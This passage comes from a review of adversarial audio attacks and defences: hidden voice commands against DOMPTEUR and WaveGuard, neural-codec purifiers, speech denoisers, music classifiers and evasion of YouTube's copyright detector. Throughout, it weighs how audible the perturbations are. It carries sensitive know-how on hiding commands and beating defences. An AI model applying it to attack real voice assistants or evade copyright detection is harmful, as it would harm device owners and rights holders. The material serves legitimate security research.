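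Arithmetic also suggests that a smaller perturbation than the one measured at −15.62 dB would work. If an attacker replaced the recording with a command of equal energy, the perturbation would be the command minus the original. Its energy would be about twice the original's, which gives an ordinary SNR of about −3 dB. The segmental SNR would be lower, because the command would fill some of the original's pauses, but it might well stay above −15.62 dB. Listeners would hear the command, so this change wouldn't help an attacker who wants to hide it.

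Eisenhofer and colleagues checked that the attack had stopped improving after 2,000 steps, and they acknowledge that other recordings, sentences or attack methods might succeed. The results support the claim that the defence makes known attacks louder and less reliable, but they are much weaker evidence that every attack at Φ = 12 must be that loud.

### Birdsong and music as carriers

An attacker can also hide a command in sounds other than speech, so Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 recordings of birdsong and 50 of music.

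| System | Birdsong, successes | Birdsong, average SNR | Music, successes | Music, average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, attack without hiding | 50 | 11.83 dB | 45 | 23.26 dB |
| Undefended, attack with hiding | 5 | 17.76 dB | 3 | 28.06 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 9.58 dB | 50 | 26.35 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 31 | −2.15 dB | 45 | 16.03 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 5 | −12.25 dB | 3 | 1.94 dB |

With music, the defence at Φ = 0 helped the attacker. The attack succeeded on five more recordings than it had without a defence, and its average perturbation had only about half the energy (26.35 dB against 23.26 dB). The quieter average includes recordings on which the attack had failed without the defence. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not explain why the defence helped. Perhaps the filter deletes quiet musical detail that would otherwise interfere with the hidden command.

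At Φ = 6, the attack on music succeeded as often as it had on the undefended recogniser, but the perturbation had about five times the energy. At Φ = 12, the attack succeeded only three times, and the perturbation was still a little quieter than the music. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution against comparing the segmental SNR for music with that for speech, because music varies more in loudness, which raises the SNR. They say the altered music sounds about as distorted as the other recordings.

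The hidden attack on the undefended recogniser succeeded surprisingly rarely here, five times on birdsong and three times on music. In the earlier study by Schönherr and colleagues, hiding the perturbation rarely prevented the attack from succeeding on music. That study allowed up to 5,000 steps instead of 2,000 and used different recordings and sentences, so running the attack for more steps might have produced a stronger baseline.

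### The listening test

To find out what people hear, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 online participants for a MUSHRA test. Each person rated six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Every set had six versions:

- the hidden reference
- the hidden attack on the undefended recogniser
- the attacks on DOMPTEUR at Φ = 0, Φ = 6 and Φ = 12
- the anchor

The anchor contained noise from all three attacks on DOMPTEUR, at a level at least 6 dB worse than any attack in the set. The results exclude people who couldn't tell the anchor from the reference. Participants had to use a computer but could choose between headphones and loudspeakers.

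The researchers selected recordings on which every attack had succeeded, and among these preferred the ones with the quietest perturbations at Φ = 12. This favours the attacker, which makes the test stricter for the defence. It also leaves little speech to choose from, because only two speech recordings in the main experiment had yielded a success at Φ = 12.

In the main result, the version a listener heard accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the ratings (effect size η² = 0.765). Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude from this that DOMPTEUR forces perturbations into the audible range.

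This number doesn't support that conclusion, because the calculation includes the reference and the anchor. Suppose listeners gave the reference 95 points on average, the anchor 5, and each of the four attacks 50. If individual ratings varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 15, η² would be 0.75. So η² could be close to the published value even if attacks on the defended and undefended systems sounded equally bad.

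A direct comparison would be between the ratings of the hidden attack on the undefended recogniser and the ratings of each attack on DOMPTEUR. Eisenhofer and colleagues plot the ratings from listeners who used loudspeakers, but they do not report the averages or a statistical test between the systems.

Their second analysis provides indirect evidence. For each type of sound, they fitted a straight line to predict ratings from the version. They report one slope for all six versions, which suggests that they numbered the versions in order from the reference to the anchor. With that numbering, the line could have explained at most 71% of the variation if listeners had rated the four attacks equally. It explained 82% for speech and 76% for music, so listeners must have rated some attacks worse than others. For birdsong it explained 69%, which is consistent with either equal or unequal ratings.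 The analysis doesn't show how much worse the attacks on DOMPTEUR sounded, or whether the difference was already present at Φ = 0.

Because listeners had the original, the test measures whether they can tell the two versions apart. This hardly matters at Φ = 12, at least for speech. An SNR of −15.62 dB means the noise in a typical segment has about 36 times the energy of the speech, and nobody would need the original to notice it. At Φ = 0, the perturbations were much quieter and the attack succeeded on every recording, so it would be more useful to know whether people notice anything when they hear only the altered version.

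### Audible noise without audible words

Eisenhofer and colleagues' more ambitious goal was to force an attacker to change a recording so much that people would hear the attacker's words. The perturbation would then be category-changing, like the attacks on robust image classifiers that turned a dog into a fish. The researchers did not reach this goal, and they describe DOMPTEUR as a first step towards it. Its filters control which sounds reach the recogniser, but they do not make the recogniser interpret those sounds as people do. A listener may hear loud noise over a sentence without realising that the noise contains a command.

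This difference affects how much protection the defence gives. Most of Fang and colleagues' listeners heard only noise when the audio was played over loudspeakers, and someone who hears only noise may blame a poor recording or a faulty loudspeaker.

The evidence on DOMPTEUR's robustness comes from its own designers. The project's code page, RUB-SysSec's *Dompteur*, offers the trained models, the attack and the recordings from the listening test, so an outside team could try a better search, as Zhang and colleagues did with *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The latest dated update on that page, from November 2021, is a standalone version of the filter.

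Researchers have applied psychoacoustic hiding to other systems. *Beyond L_p clipping* (2021) used masking thresholds against both traditional recognisers and end-to-end ones, in which a single network turns sound into text. Of 100 participants, 80 found all of its recordings less noisy than those from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that ignored masking. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applied the technique to systems that clean up noisy speech, to make them output different speech. It let the perturbation exceed the masking threshold by 0 to 40 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues say their filters would work with any recogniser, but they tested them only on Kaldi.

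An audible attack may also go unnoticed. *Hearing Without Noticing?* argues that making perturbations smaller has not produced stealthy attacks on commercial systems in real rooms. Its attack selects suitable music to carry the command and accounts for listeners' attention. Deleting inaudible sound offers no obvious protection against changes that people can hear but don't attend to.

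## Recordings that must survive rooms, filters and codecs

An attacker who knows DOMPTEUR knows which sounds its filters will delete, but a room's effect on sound is harder to predict. When a loudspeaker plays a recording, echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the pattern changes with the size of the room and the position of the microphone. An attacker who doesn't know the room needs a perturbation that works in many of them. Some defences create a similar problem by filtering, compressing or rebuilding the sound.

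### Why survival can take more energy

To prepare for many rooms, an attacker can average the loss over them:

min over δ of the average over t in T of L(t(x + δ), y′), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here t is one transformation, such as the echo of a particular room, and T is the set of transformations that the perturbation should survive. The loss L is low when the recogniser outputs the attacker's sentence, y′. An ordinary attack is the special case in which T contains only the transformation that leaves the audio unchanged.

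Suppose a recogniser's score depends linearly on the amplitudes in two frequency bands, with weights of 4 and 3, and an attacker must raise the score by 10. If the recording goes straight into the recogniser, the lowest-energy perturbation has an amplitude of 1.6 in the first band and 1.2 in the second, giving an energy of 1.6² + 1.2² = 4.

Suppose that one room absorbs the first band completely and another absorbs the second. A perturbation that works in both rooms needs amplitudes of 2.5 and 3.3, and its energy is about 17, more than four times as much. If the attacker instead faces one known filter that always removes the first band, the whole perturbation moves into the second band, which changes its spectrum and gives it an energy of about 11.

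The extra energy need not be audible, because the original sound may mask it.

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* averaged over 615 recorded room responses when generating its perturbations and kept them between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, partly so that loudspeakers and microphones would not cut them off. Its six altered music clips worked every time, through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and over the radio. Their SNRs ranged from 13.4 dB to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has about 95% as much energy as the music. Listeners still showed no sign of understanding the hidden phrases.

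### The same attack with and without rooms

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested listeners on perturbations, only some of which were designed to survive being played in a room. The attacks tried to make Lingvo, an end-to-end speech recogniser, transcribe whole sentences chosen by the attacker. The first attack was fed directly into the recogniser and used masking to hide the perturbation. The second averaged over 1,000 simulated rooms and did not use masking. The third started from the second and tried to push the perturbation below the masking threshold.

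The researchers tested the room versions in 100 new simulated rooms. They also asked people recruited online to listen through headphones and let them replay the recordings as often as they wanted.

| | Direct version, with masking | Room version, no masking | Room version, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulated rooms | 0% | 63% | 50% |
| Altered clips called noisy when heard alone | 23% | 100% | 83% |
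| Clean clips called noisy in the same experiment | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| Original chosen as the more natural of two clips | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| Altered clip called different from the original | 24% | 95% | 71% |

In the experiment on the direct version, people also called 15% of identical pairs different.

The direct version worked on all 1,000 recordings when the audio did not pass through a room. People who heard one of its clips alone reported noise about as often as they did for clean clips. When they could compare the clip with the original, they picked out the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which did not account for masking, sounded noisy to 66% of listeners.

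When the perturbation had to survive playback in a room, most people noticed it even without hearing the original. Listeners judged the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one 91% of the time, but 83% of the masked clips still sounded noisy.

People called fewer clean clips noisy in the room experiment than in the other listening experiment. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. This effect is far too small to explain the rise from 23% to 83%.

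The attack's design helps explain why masking worked so much less well here. Its objective combined the loss with a penalty for exceeding the masking threshold:

average over t of [ L(t(x + δ), y′) + α · (amount by which δ exceeds the threshold) ]

The program raised α, the weight on the penalty, when the attack succeeded in several randomly chosen rooms and lowered it when the attack failed. This let the perturbation exceed the threshold where the attack required it. Even so, 19% of the room perturbations stopped working reliably during this step.

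This is good evidence that a demanding obstacle can make a known attack more audible. The simulated rooms were not a defence, though, and using similar processing as one would make transcription less accurate. Lingvo transcribed 59% of clean sentences perfectly without a room, but only 31% of a smaller sample in simulated rooms. The perturbations also never passed through a real loudspeaker and microphone, which might have required further changes.

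### Comparing two transcripts

A defender can also use a transformation to detect attacks. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a transformation. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, while an attack should give different text. If the share of characters that differ exceeds a threshold, it treats the recording as adversarial.

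They tried five transformations. Three were simple: reducing the sampling rate, rounding the sound wave to coarser levels, and weakening very low and high frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description of what matters in speech.

The Mel version measures the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. It discards the phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle, and estimates a new sound wave from those energies. Linear prediction models each short stretch of speech as a sound source passing through a filter that represents the vocal tract. It keeps the filter and replaces the source with random noise.

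All five transformations worked well against attackers who did not know about them. They identified 95% to 100% of clips correctly in tests with the room-robust attack of Qin and colleagues. That attack was optimized to survive echoes, which did little to help it survive other kinds of change. A perturbation tends to survive the transformations that were averaged over when it was optimized, but it survives others only by chance.

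An adaptive attacker has to make the transcripts of the original recording and its transformed copy both match the target sentence, so the average covers both recordings. Hussain and colleagues tested this on 100 recordings with DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. They considered a defence broken when its AUC fell to 0.5 or below. The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

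| Defence | Average largest change to any sample | Relative loudness | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Frequency filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Coarser levels | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Linear prediction | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Samples can range from −32,768 to 32,767. The largest change to any sample needed to break the Mel version was 2,461 according to the paper's results table, or 2,479 according to its text. With either figure, the largest change needed for the Mel and linear-prediction versions was more than 25 times that for the undefended recogniser. Frequency filtering barely increased the change needed.

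The loudness figure is the conventional decibel measure that Vadillo and Santana found to be a poor guide to what people hear:

relative loudness = 20 · log₁₀(perturbation's peak / recording's peak)

The perturbation's peak is about 0.5% of the recording's peak at −45.3 dB and about 18% at −15.1 dB. Hussain and colleagues compare these figures with −31 dB, which is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

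They infer from these loudness figures, without a listening panel's judgements, that the largest perturbations are audible and the small ones are not. The conclusion is plausible for the two strongest defences, because ordinary speech is usually well below its peak, and steady noise at nearly a fifth of that peak would be hard to miss. It is less safe to assume that nobody would hear the perturbations that broke the simple transformations.

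The exact size of the increase is also uncertain. The attack lowered its limit on the perturbation each time it succeeded, but when it never succeeded, it returned the last perturbation it had tried, and the averages include these failures. Against the Mel version, only 31% of the transformed recordings gave the exact target sentence even at the highest limit, so successful attacks may have needed smaller perturbations than the average. The attack also did not use masking to hide its changes.

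Smaller perturbations failed in these tests. With changes of up to 500, about six times the undefended average, the detector still scored 0.97 with Mel and 0.94 with linear prediction. The results suggest that attacks have to be louder to beat these two of the five defences, at least for the attack that Hussain and colleagues tried.

### Neural codecs

Newer defences use neural audio codecs, which are networks trained to compress sound. An encoder turns a recording into lists of numbers, and the codec replaces each list with the closest entry in a learned table, called a codebook. A second codebook encodes what the first missed, and each later one encodes what is still missing. A decoder then rebuilds the sound. Using fewer codebooks removes more of the perturbation but also more of the speech.

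*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, along with the conventional formats MP3 and Opus. The attacks were designed to cause as many transcription errors as possible, rather than to produce a particular sentence. The table gives word error rates for the base version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Perturbation budgets are fractions of the recording's peak.

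| Attack and budget | No defence | MP3 | Opus | EnCodec | DAC | Mimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the codec, 0.001 | 38.5% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| First adaptive attack, 0.005 | – | 59.2% | 21.9% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| First adaptive attack, 0.01 | – | 104.7% | 32.6% | 11.2% | 8.7% | 10.8% |
| First adaptive attack, 0.02 | – | 107.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% | 16.1% | 23.2% |

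Whisper's error rate was 5.25% without an attack or a codec. All three neural codecs therefore removed most of the damage from the attack designed without accounting for them. Mimi left the fewest errors against that attack.

The codecs themselves cause part of the remaining error. The 7% error rates under the first adaptive attack suggest that they add at most about two percentage points for Whisper, assuming that the attack did not accidentally improve the transcripts. Conventional compression was more harmful to another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. The attack that ignored the codec raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate from 3.9% to 10.1%, and passing the attacked recordings through MP3 raised it to 17.5%.

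In the table, the first adaptive attack caused fewer errors with all three neural codecs than the attack that ignored the codec. This is a warning sign, because an attack that takes the codec into account and has five times the budget should do at least as well. Choosing the closest codebook entry gives no useful gradient, since a small change in the sound usually leaves the choice the same. The first adaptive attack got around this by treating the codec as if it left the sound unchanged, so its gradients were a poor guide to which changes would survive.

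Prescott and colleagues then used an attack that replaces the closest entry with a weighted blend of nearby ones. The blend gradually approaches the codec's real choice during the search, and the final test always uses the real codec. At a budget of 0.005, this attack caused substantially more errors than the other two when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks.

The new attack also largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate setting. Against the attack that ignored the codec, a moderate setting had often seemed best because it removed much of the perturbation without damaging the speech too badly. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the setting that appears best depends on the attack used to test it. They do not claim that their new attack is the strongest possible.

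They also used no human listeners and estimated distortion with PESQ, on which a clean recording scored 4.64. Without a codec, attacks on Whisper scored 4.12 at a budget of 0.001, 2.85 at 0.005 and 1.59 at 0.02. Random noise of the same size had similar scores, so PESQ mostly reflected the size of the budget. A budget of 0.02 corresponds to −34 dB on the peak measure, which is quiet by the standards of earlier work, but these recordings score near the bottom of the PESQ scale.

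The first adaptive attack is weak evidence that neural codecs force attackers to make very noticeable changes. With DAC, a budget of 0.02 caused fewer errors than 0.001 had caused without a defence, but a later attack did more damage without a larger budget. As with the diffusion purifiers for images, an attacker could gain by changing the perturbation's pattern instead of its size. The study doesn't measure how much extra noise, if any, the best attack would need.

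### Hidden attacks on speech denoisers

Speech denoisers remove background noise from calls and recordings. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that small perturbations could make four open-source denoisers (Demucs, FRCRN, MP-SENet and Full-SubNet+) turn clear speech into gibberish.

Schwarzer and colleagues' attack made the output as unlike the clean speech as possible according to STOI, a formula that estimates how intelligible speech is. At each step, it reduced any part of the perturbation that exceeded a limit based on masking. Earlier listening tests had shown that people could sometimes hear attacks just below the usual threshold, so they set the limit 12 dB below that threshold, or 16 dB below it for clips in their own listening tests. They also accounted for masking just before and after a loud sound.

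The attack worked even with almost no background noise to mask the perturbation. Full-SubNet+ resisted the attack better than the other models, but only because its gradients became so large that the attack's calculations failed. Schwarzer and colleagues do not regard this as reliable protection.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took part in the listening tests, which covered the other three denoisers. First they transcribed 18 clips: six altered recordings, six denoised versions of clean recordings, and six denoised versions of altered recordings. They could understand the first two kinds reasonably well but got almost no words right in the third, so denoising had made the altered recordings unintelligible.

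The second part was an ABX test, in which people hear two versions of a recording and say which one matches a third. Across 12 pairs, participants averaged 59%, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about 18% of trials. Scores varied considerably between people and clips, and the average was not significantly above chance. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less cautious statistical test might have found a significant difference.

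The result suggests that even specialists found the changes hard to hear beside the original, but it doesn't prove that the changes were inaudible. An ordinary listener without the original would probably notice less. Anyone who heard the gibberish in the denoiser's output, however, would know that something had gone wrong, though not necessarily that an attack had caused it.

Simulated rooms made the attack harder to hide here too. Schwarzer and colleagues had to relax the masking limit by 6 dB, which allows four times as much energy, and could then hear slight crackling in the speech. They thought it would be barely noticeable in practice but did not test this version on the panel. The attack still worked on every denoiser except Full-SubNet+. Audibility increased less than in the study by Qin and colleagues, perhaps partly because each perturbation was tailored to one known room, which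 is an easier task.

An attacker who doesn't know what someone will say needs one perturbation that works on many sentences. It has to stay below the masking threshold of every sentence, so the lowest threshold at each moment and frequency sets the limit. The attack caused only slight damage within that limit, even when the sentences shared the same room and background noise. This suggests that a more general attack would have to be louder, but the researchers did not test how loud.

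The only defence tested was adding white noise before the denoiser. It restored much of the lost intelligibility, but only when the noise was strong enough to harm the denoiser's normal performance. The attack did not account for the noise, so the experiment can't show whether an adaptive attacker would need a more audible perturbation. Allowing louder perturbations did not seem to help the attack withstand the noise, which removed a similar proportion of the damage whether the masking limit was 8, 12 or 16 dB below the usual threshold.

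## Music: listening tests, metrics and defended classifiers

Some changes are easier to hide in music than in speech, and others are harder. A full band fills much of the audible range, so it can mask noise that would stand out in the pauses between spoken words. Music can also change a great deal without sounding wrong. Few people object if a choir sings a piece three semitones lower or a dance band plays it 10% faster, although almost every sample value in the recording is different. But many listeners already know the song, and a change that a newcomer would notice only by comparing the two versions may be conspicuous to a fan who remembers the original.

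Programs that analyse music can fail on changes that listeners accept. *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which Bob Sturm fooled genre classifiers with random filters, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Listeners could hear the filtering but clearly recognised the genre. A slight tempo change also fooled a rhythm classifier.

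### Genre and instrument classifiers

Sturm also took part in an early test of adversarial training on music. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, trained two kinds of network to sort Latin music into ten genres. A plain network classified each 46-millisecond slice of a recording separately, and the system averaged the results. A convolutional network processed 100 overlapping slices at a time, or about 2.35 seconds of music.

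For the defence, they added a one-step gradient attack to the training of each network. They then attacked the networks with up to 100 steps and no limit on perturbation size, stopping when the network was at least 50% confident in a wrong genre.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Plain, adversarially trained | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
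| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

Changing the type of network made the successful perturbations 28 dB louder, which is about 650 times the energy. Adversarial training made them 1.3 dB louder for the plain network and no louder for the convolutional one, and it lowered each network's accuracy on ordinary inputs by seven or eight points. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial inputs are so densely packed in such a large space that training on a few of them gives little protection against the rest. Their defence was also weaker than the training against many-step attacks that Mądry and colleagues introduced two years later.

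The figures for the convolutional network probably overstate how loud an attack must be. The attack had no size limit but still left 21% of the network's answers correct, so its search must have got stuck on those recordings and may have missed quieter perturbations on the others.

Kereliuk and colleagues listened to some altered songs and found that the changes were perceptible but very minor, and left the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments the same. Those songs came from attacks on a plain network, at average SNRs of 26.8 and 34.5 dB. They are little evidence of how noticeable the changes were in the attacks on the convolutional network, whose perturbations had more than a tenth of the music's energy.

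Prinz and Flexer chose sounds that mask perturbations less. Their classifier assigned short recordings, mostly isolated notes, single instruments or singing, to one of 12 sources. They tried four attacks on 200 recordings, without testing a defence, and adjusted each attack's settings to get the highest SNR for a required number of successes.

| Attack | Average SNR with at least 150 successes | Average SNR with at least 180 successes |
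|---|---|---|
| One-step | −7.7 dB | −24.8 dB (179 successes) |
| Many-step | 40.1 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 44.2 dB | 43.0 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner's, with a penalty for changing the spectrum | 43.8 dB | 39.5 dB |

Prinz and Flexer could barely hear the perturbations at about 40 dB, or heard them as faint high-frequency noise, but they did not test this with a listening panel. White noise at a similar level lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 83.5% to 79%, while Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered it to 20% or less.

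The best search needed almost 70 dB less noise than the one-step attack to fool the same undefended model. This difference is far larger than any produced by a defence in the 2015 experiment.

### Turning listeners' ratings into a metric

*Perception-Aware Attack* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2022) used people's ratings to design an attack on YouTube's copyright detector, which looks for protected songs in uploaded videos. The detector's design is secret, but detectors of this kind often store the strongest peaks in a song's spectrum and the time between them, because these survive noise and compression. Earlier work had found YouTube's detector somewhat resistant to noise. Nobody had presented it as a defended model, but it raises a similar question about noticeability, since an attacker who relies on noise may have to add a lot of it.

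The researchers made 60 pairs of five-second clips from eight genres and altered one clip in each pair by adding either noise or extra notes on various instruments. Thirty-five students, all using the same model of earphones, listened to both versions as often as they wanted and rated the difference from 0 to 5. A rating between 1 and 2 meant they noticed something small only after many replays. A rating between 2 and 3 meant the change was noticeable but not noisy, and a rating above 4 meant it was very noisy.

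For each pair, a program then measured how far the altered clip departed from the original in four respects:

- pitch
- rhythm
- timbre, the mixture of overtones that makes a violin sound different from a flute
- loudness

It calculated each feature for short moments of both clips, aligned the moments so that a small delay would not count as a large change, and combined the differences into one number per feature. Duan and colleagues fitted five types of statistical model to predict the average rating from these four numbers. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Duan and colleagues called its prediction qDev, for "quantified deviation".

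The predictions ranked the pairs almost exactly as listeners did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.39 for the ℓ2 norm, 0.09 for the ℓ∞ norm and 0.01 for SNR. Loudness still mattered, since removing it from the model more than doubled the average squared error, while removing any other feature raised it by less than a quarter.

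The 0.96 correlation probably overstates how well the new metric works. Duan and colleagues later call the model's error on these clips its training error, so they may have calculated the correlation on pairs used to train the model. On new clips, its typical error rose from about 0.4 points to 0.64 for listeners who had helped train it and 0.76 for new listeners. The metric also depends heavily on which kinds of changes it was trained on. When the researchers trained it only on added notes, without the noise, its squared error on new clips roughly quadrupled.

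### Extra instruments instead of noise

The metric led Duan and colleagues to a different perturbation, in which they mixed in quiet instruments playing the same notes as the song. This adds overtones, and therefore new peaks in the spectrum, but hardly changes the melody or the beat. In one comparison, the added instrument changed the loudness more than random noise did (2,873 against 1,988 on the program's scale) but had a lower predicted deviation (2.23 against 3.86). The attack tried different mixtures of instruments and kept the one with the lowest predicted deviation that still fooled a copyright detector the researchers had built.

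The listening test used clips with perturbations just strong enough to get past YouTube's detector. Fourteen of the original raters and 15 new ones compared these clips with the unmodified versions. The table gives their average ratings for classical music.

| Attack | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruments | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Masking-based noise | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Earlier norm-based attack | 3.15 | 2.91 |
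| Random noise | 3.40 | 3.12 |

The added instruments had the best ratings in every genre, but their average ratings for rock were still 2.04 and 2.60, so people usually heard the change. The new raters' scores are better evidence, because the attack had minimised a prediction based partly on the other group's answers.

Duan and colleagues then played 30-second clips without the originals, which tests whether a change is conspicuous. People who knew the song rated the deviation from memory, and many could still hear that something was different. Across genres, their ratings averaged 1.62 in the original group and 2.12 in the new one, and rock and hip-hop again fared worst. People who didn't know the song said whether it sounded abnormal. Of these, 81% in the original group and 70% in the new one did not clearly notice anything.

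The researchers did not report answers for unaltered songs, so some of the 19% and 30% who were suspicious may not have heard the attack. The original raters had already spent a session listening for such changes, so a casual listener would probably notice less.

Getting past YouTube more reliably required larger changes to the music. The researchers uploaded 240 clips per attack to a private channel. For the added instruments, the predicted deviation rose from 1.64 at a 20% success rate to 2.53 at 80%. At 80%, masking-based noise reached about 3.6, the earlier norm-based attack almost 4 and random noise almost 5. This comparison is biased towards the added instruments, since only that attack was designed to minimise the predicted deviation, but the listening test also favoured them.

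They also compared three ways of adding notes at random, all with the same predicted deviation. Some of the added notes differed from the song in pitch, some in speed and some only in instrument.

| Predicted deviation | Pitch, success | Rhythm, success | Instrument, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% | 8% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 16% | 31% |
| 3.5 | 30% | 28% | 48% |
| 4.5 | 39% | 55% | 70% |

Changing the instrument worked best at every level. This is consistent with a detector based on spectral peaks, but it doesn't prove that YouTube's detector works this way. The test is also weak evidence about transposing or speeding up a whole song, which would keep its notes in tune and in time with one another.

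Duan and colleagues did not test any added defence. They argue that compression would leave the strong overtones in place, and that adversarial training within a norm budget would prepare a model for the wrong changes. A defender could use their metric to set the budget instead, but the metric has no usable gradient, so the defender could not efficiently search for attacks within that budget during training.

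### Two hundred listeners and six kinds of change

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a metric that a defence could use. They first tested existing metrics on 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music. The volunteers used their own headphones to listen to ten-second clips, which the researchers had altered in six ways, with randomly varied strength.

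| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Limit of 1% to 100% of the music's root-mean-square level |
| Uniform noise | Up to 0.1% to 1% of the music's peak |
| Noise in one frequency band | 10% to 50% of the band's energy |
| Pitch shift | Up to five semitones up or down |
| Speed change | Up to 20% slower or faster |
| Dynamic range compression, which turns down the loudest parts | 2:1 to 8:1 |

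These changes imitate the form of attacks, but nobody optimised them to fool a model. That could affect how noticeable they are to listeners. In the image experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, a perturbation that fitted its picture looked more distorting than the same perturbation mirrored, although both were the same size.

The study had two tasks. In one, people rated how similar the original and altered clips sounded, from 1 for identical to 5 for dissimilar, and at least five people rated each of 18,000 pairs. In the other, they heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original. Each clip had six altered versions, which make 15 pairs, so there were 45,000 comparisons in total. Each version's score was the number of comparisons it won.

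Liu and colleagues say that the clips came from 1,000 tracks, but later refer to 3,000 reference tracks. Three clips from each track would explain both figures, since 3,000 clips with six changes each make 18,000 pairs. If so, clips from the same song could have ended up in both the training set and the test set, which would make the test easier. If the volunteers played every clip in full, each listened for at least four hours on average.

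The forced choices show which changes sound worse, but not whether anyone can hear them. Each clip's six versions always share 15 wins in total, whether the changes are all inaudible or all sound bad.

### Why familiar measures do badly

On the rating task, SNR had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's judgements. A small pitch shift helps to explain why. If a 440 Hz tone in a song rises to 441 Hz, about a twenty-fifth of a semitone, hardly anyone would notice. But the original and shifted waves drift out of step, and after half a second one peaks where the other dips. Over ten seconds, the difference between them has twice the energy of the original tone, so the SNR is −3 dB. That is far worse than the SNR of a 10 dB hiss that everyone can hear.

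The best existing metric on both tasks was a version of the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), the audio counterpart of the Fréchet distance that misjudged the altered pictures in SCOOTER. A trained network turns short stretches of sound into lists of numbers, and the metric compares the statistics of two sets of these lists:

FAD = ‖μ − μ′‖₂² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and μ′ are the average lists for the original and the altered music, Σ and Σ′ are their covariances, which describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give a distance of 0. The choice of network determines which properties of the sound affect the distance. With MERT, a network trained on large amounts of music, the correlation was 0.35 for ratings and 0.44 for forced choices.

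| Metric | Correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance, which compares spectra on a logarithmic scale | 0.32 |
| FAD with VGGish, a general audio network | 0.33 |
| FAD with MERT | 0.44 |
| MERT with a simple trained addition | 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues' metric | 0.65 |

The new metric passes MERT's output through a second network. It is trained to give similar outputs for the original and altered versions of a clip, and different outputs for different clips. The researchers used the human judgements only to decide when to stop training and to test the result.

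During training, the second network also receives a description of the change, such as its strength. A defender facing an unknown perturbation has no such description, and Liu and colleagues don't explain what the network should receive instead. If the network also received the description during the test, the 0.65 may not hold for real attacks.

The 0.65 isn't directly comparable with the 0.96 that Duan and colleagues reported. Their figure uses ratings averaged over 35 people, whereas each version in the newer study was judged in only five forced choices. Scores based on so few choices are noisy, so even a perfect metric would fall short of 1.

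### A defence built on the metric

Liu and colleagues then used their metric for adversarial training, replacing the norm budget with a limit on perceptual distance, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for images. They tested this training on two tasks: finding cover versions of a song and identifying a song's genre. The cover-song score is mean average precision, which reaches 1 if the system ranks every true cover above all other songs. Each score under attack is the worst result across a set of attacks.

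| Training | Cover songs, clean | Cover songs, attacked | Genre accuracy, clean | Genre accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.845 | 0.021 | 82.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training with a norm | 0.820 | 0.315 | 80.5% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial training with the simpler MERT metric | 0.831 | 0.415 | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Adversarial training with the new metric | 0.835 | 0.535 | 81.8% | 46.5% |

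The paper's headline improvement of 9.15% is the average gain, in percentage points, over the simpler MERT metric. The average gain over standard adversarial training is almost 18 points. Performance on clean music drops by about one point.

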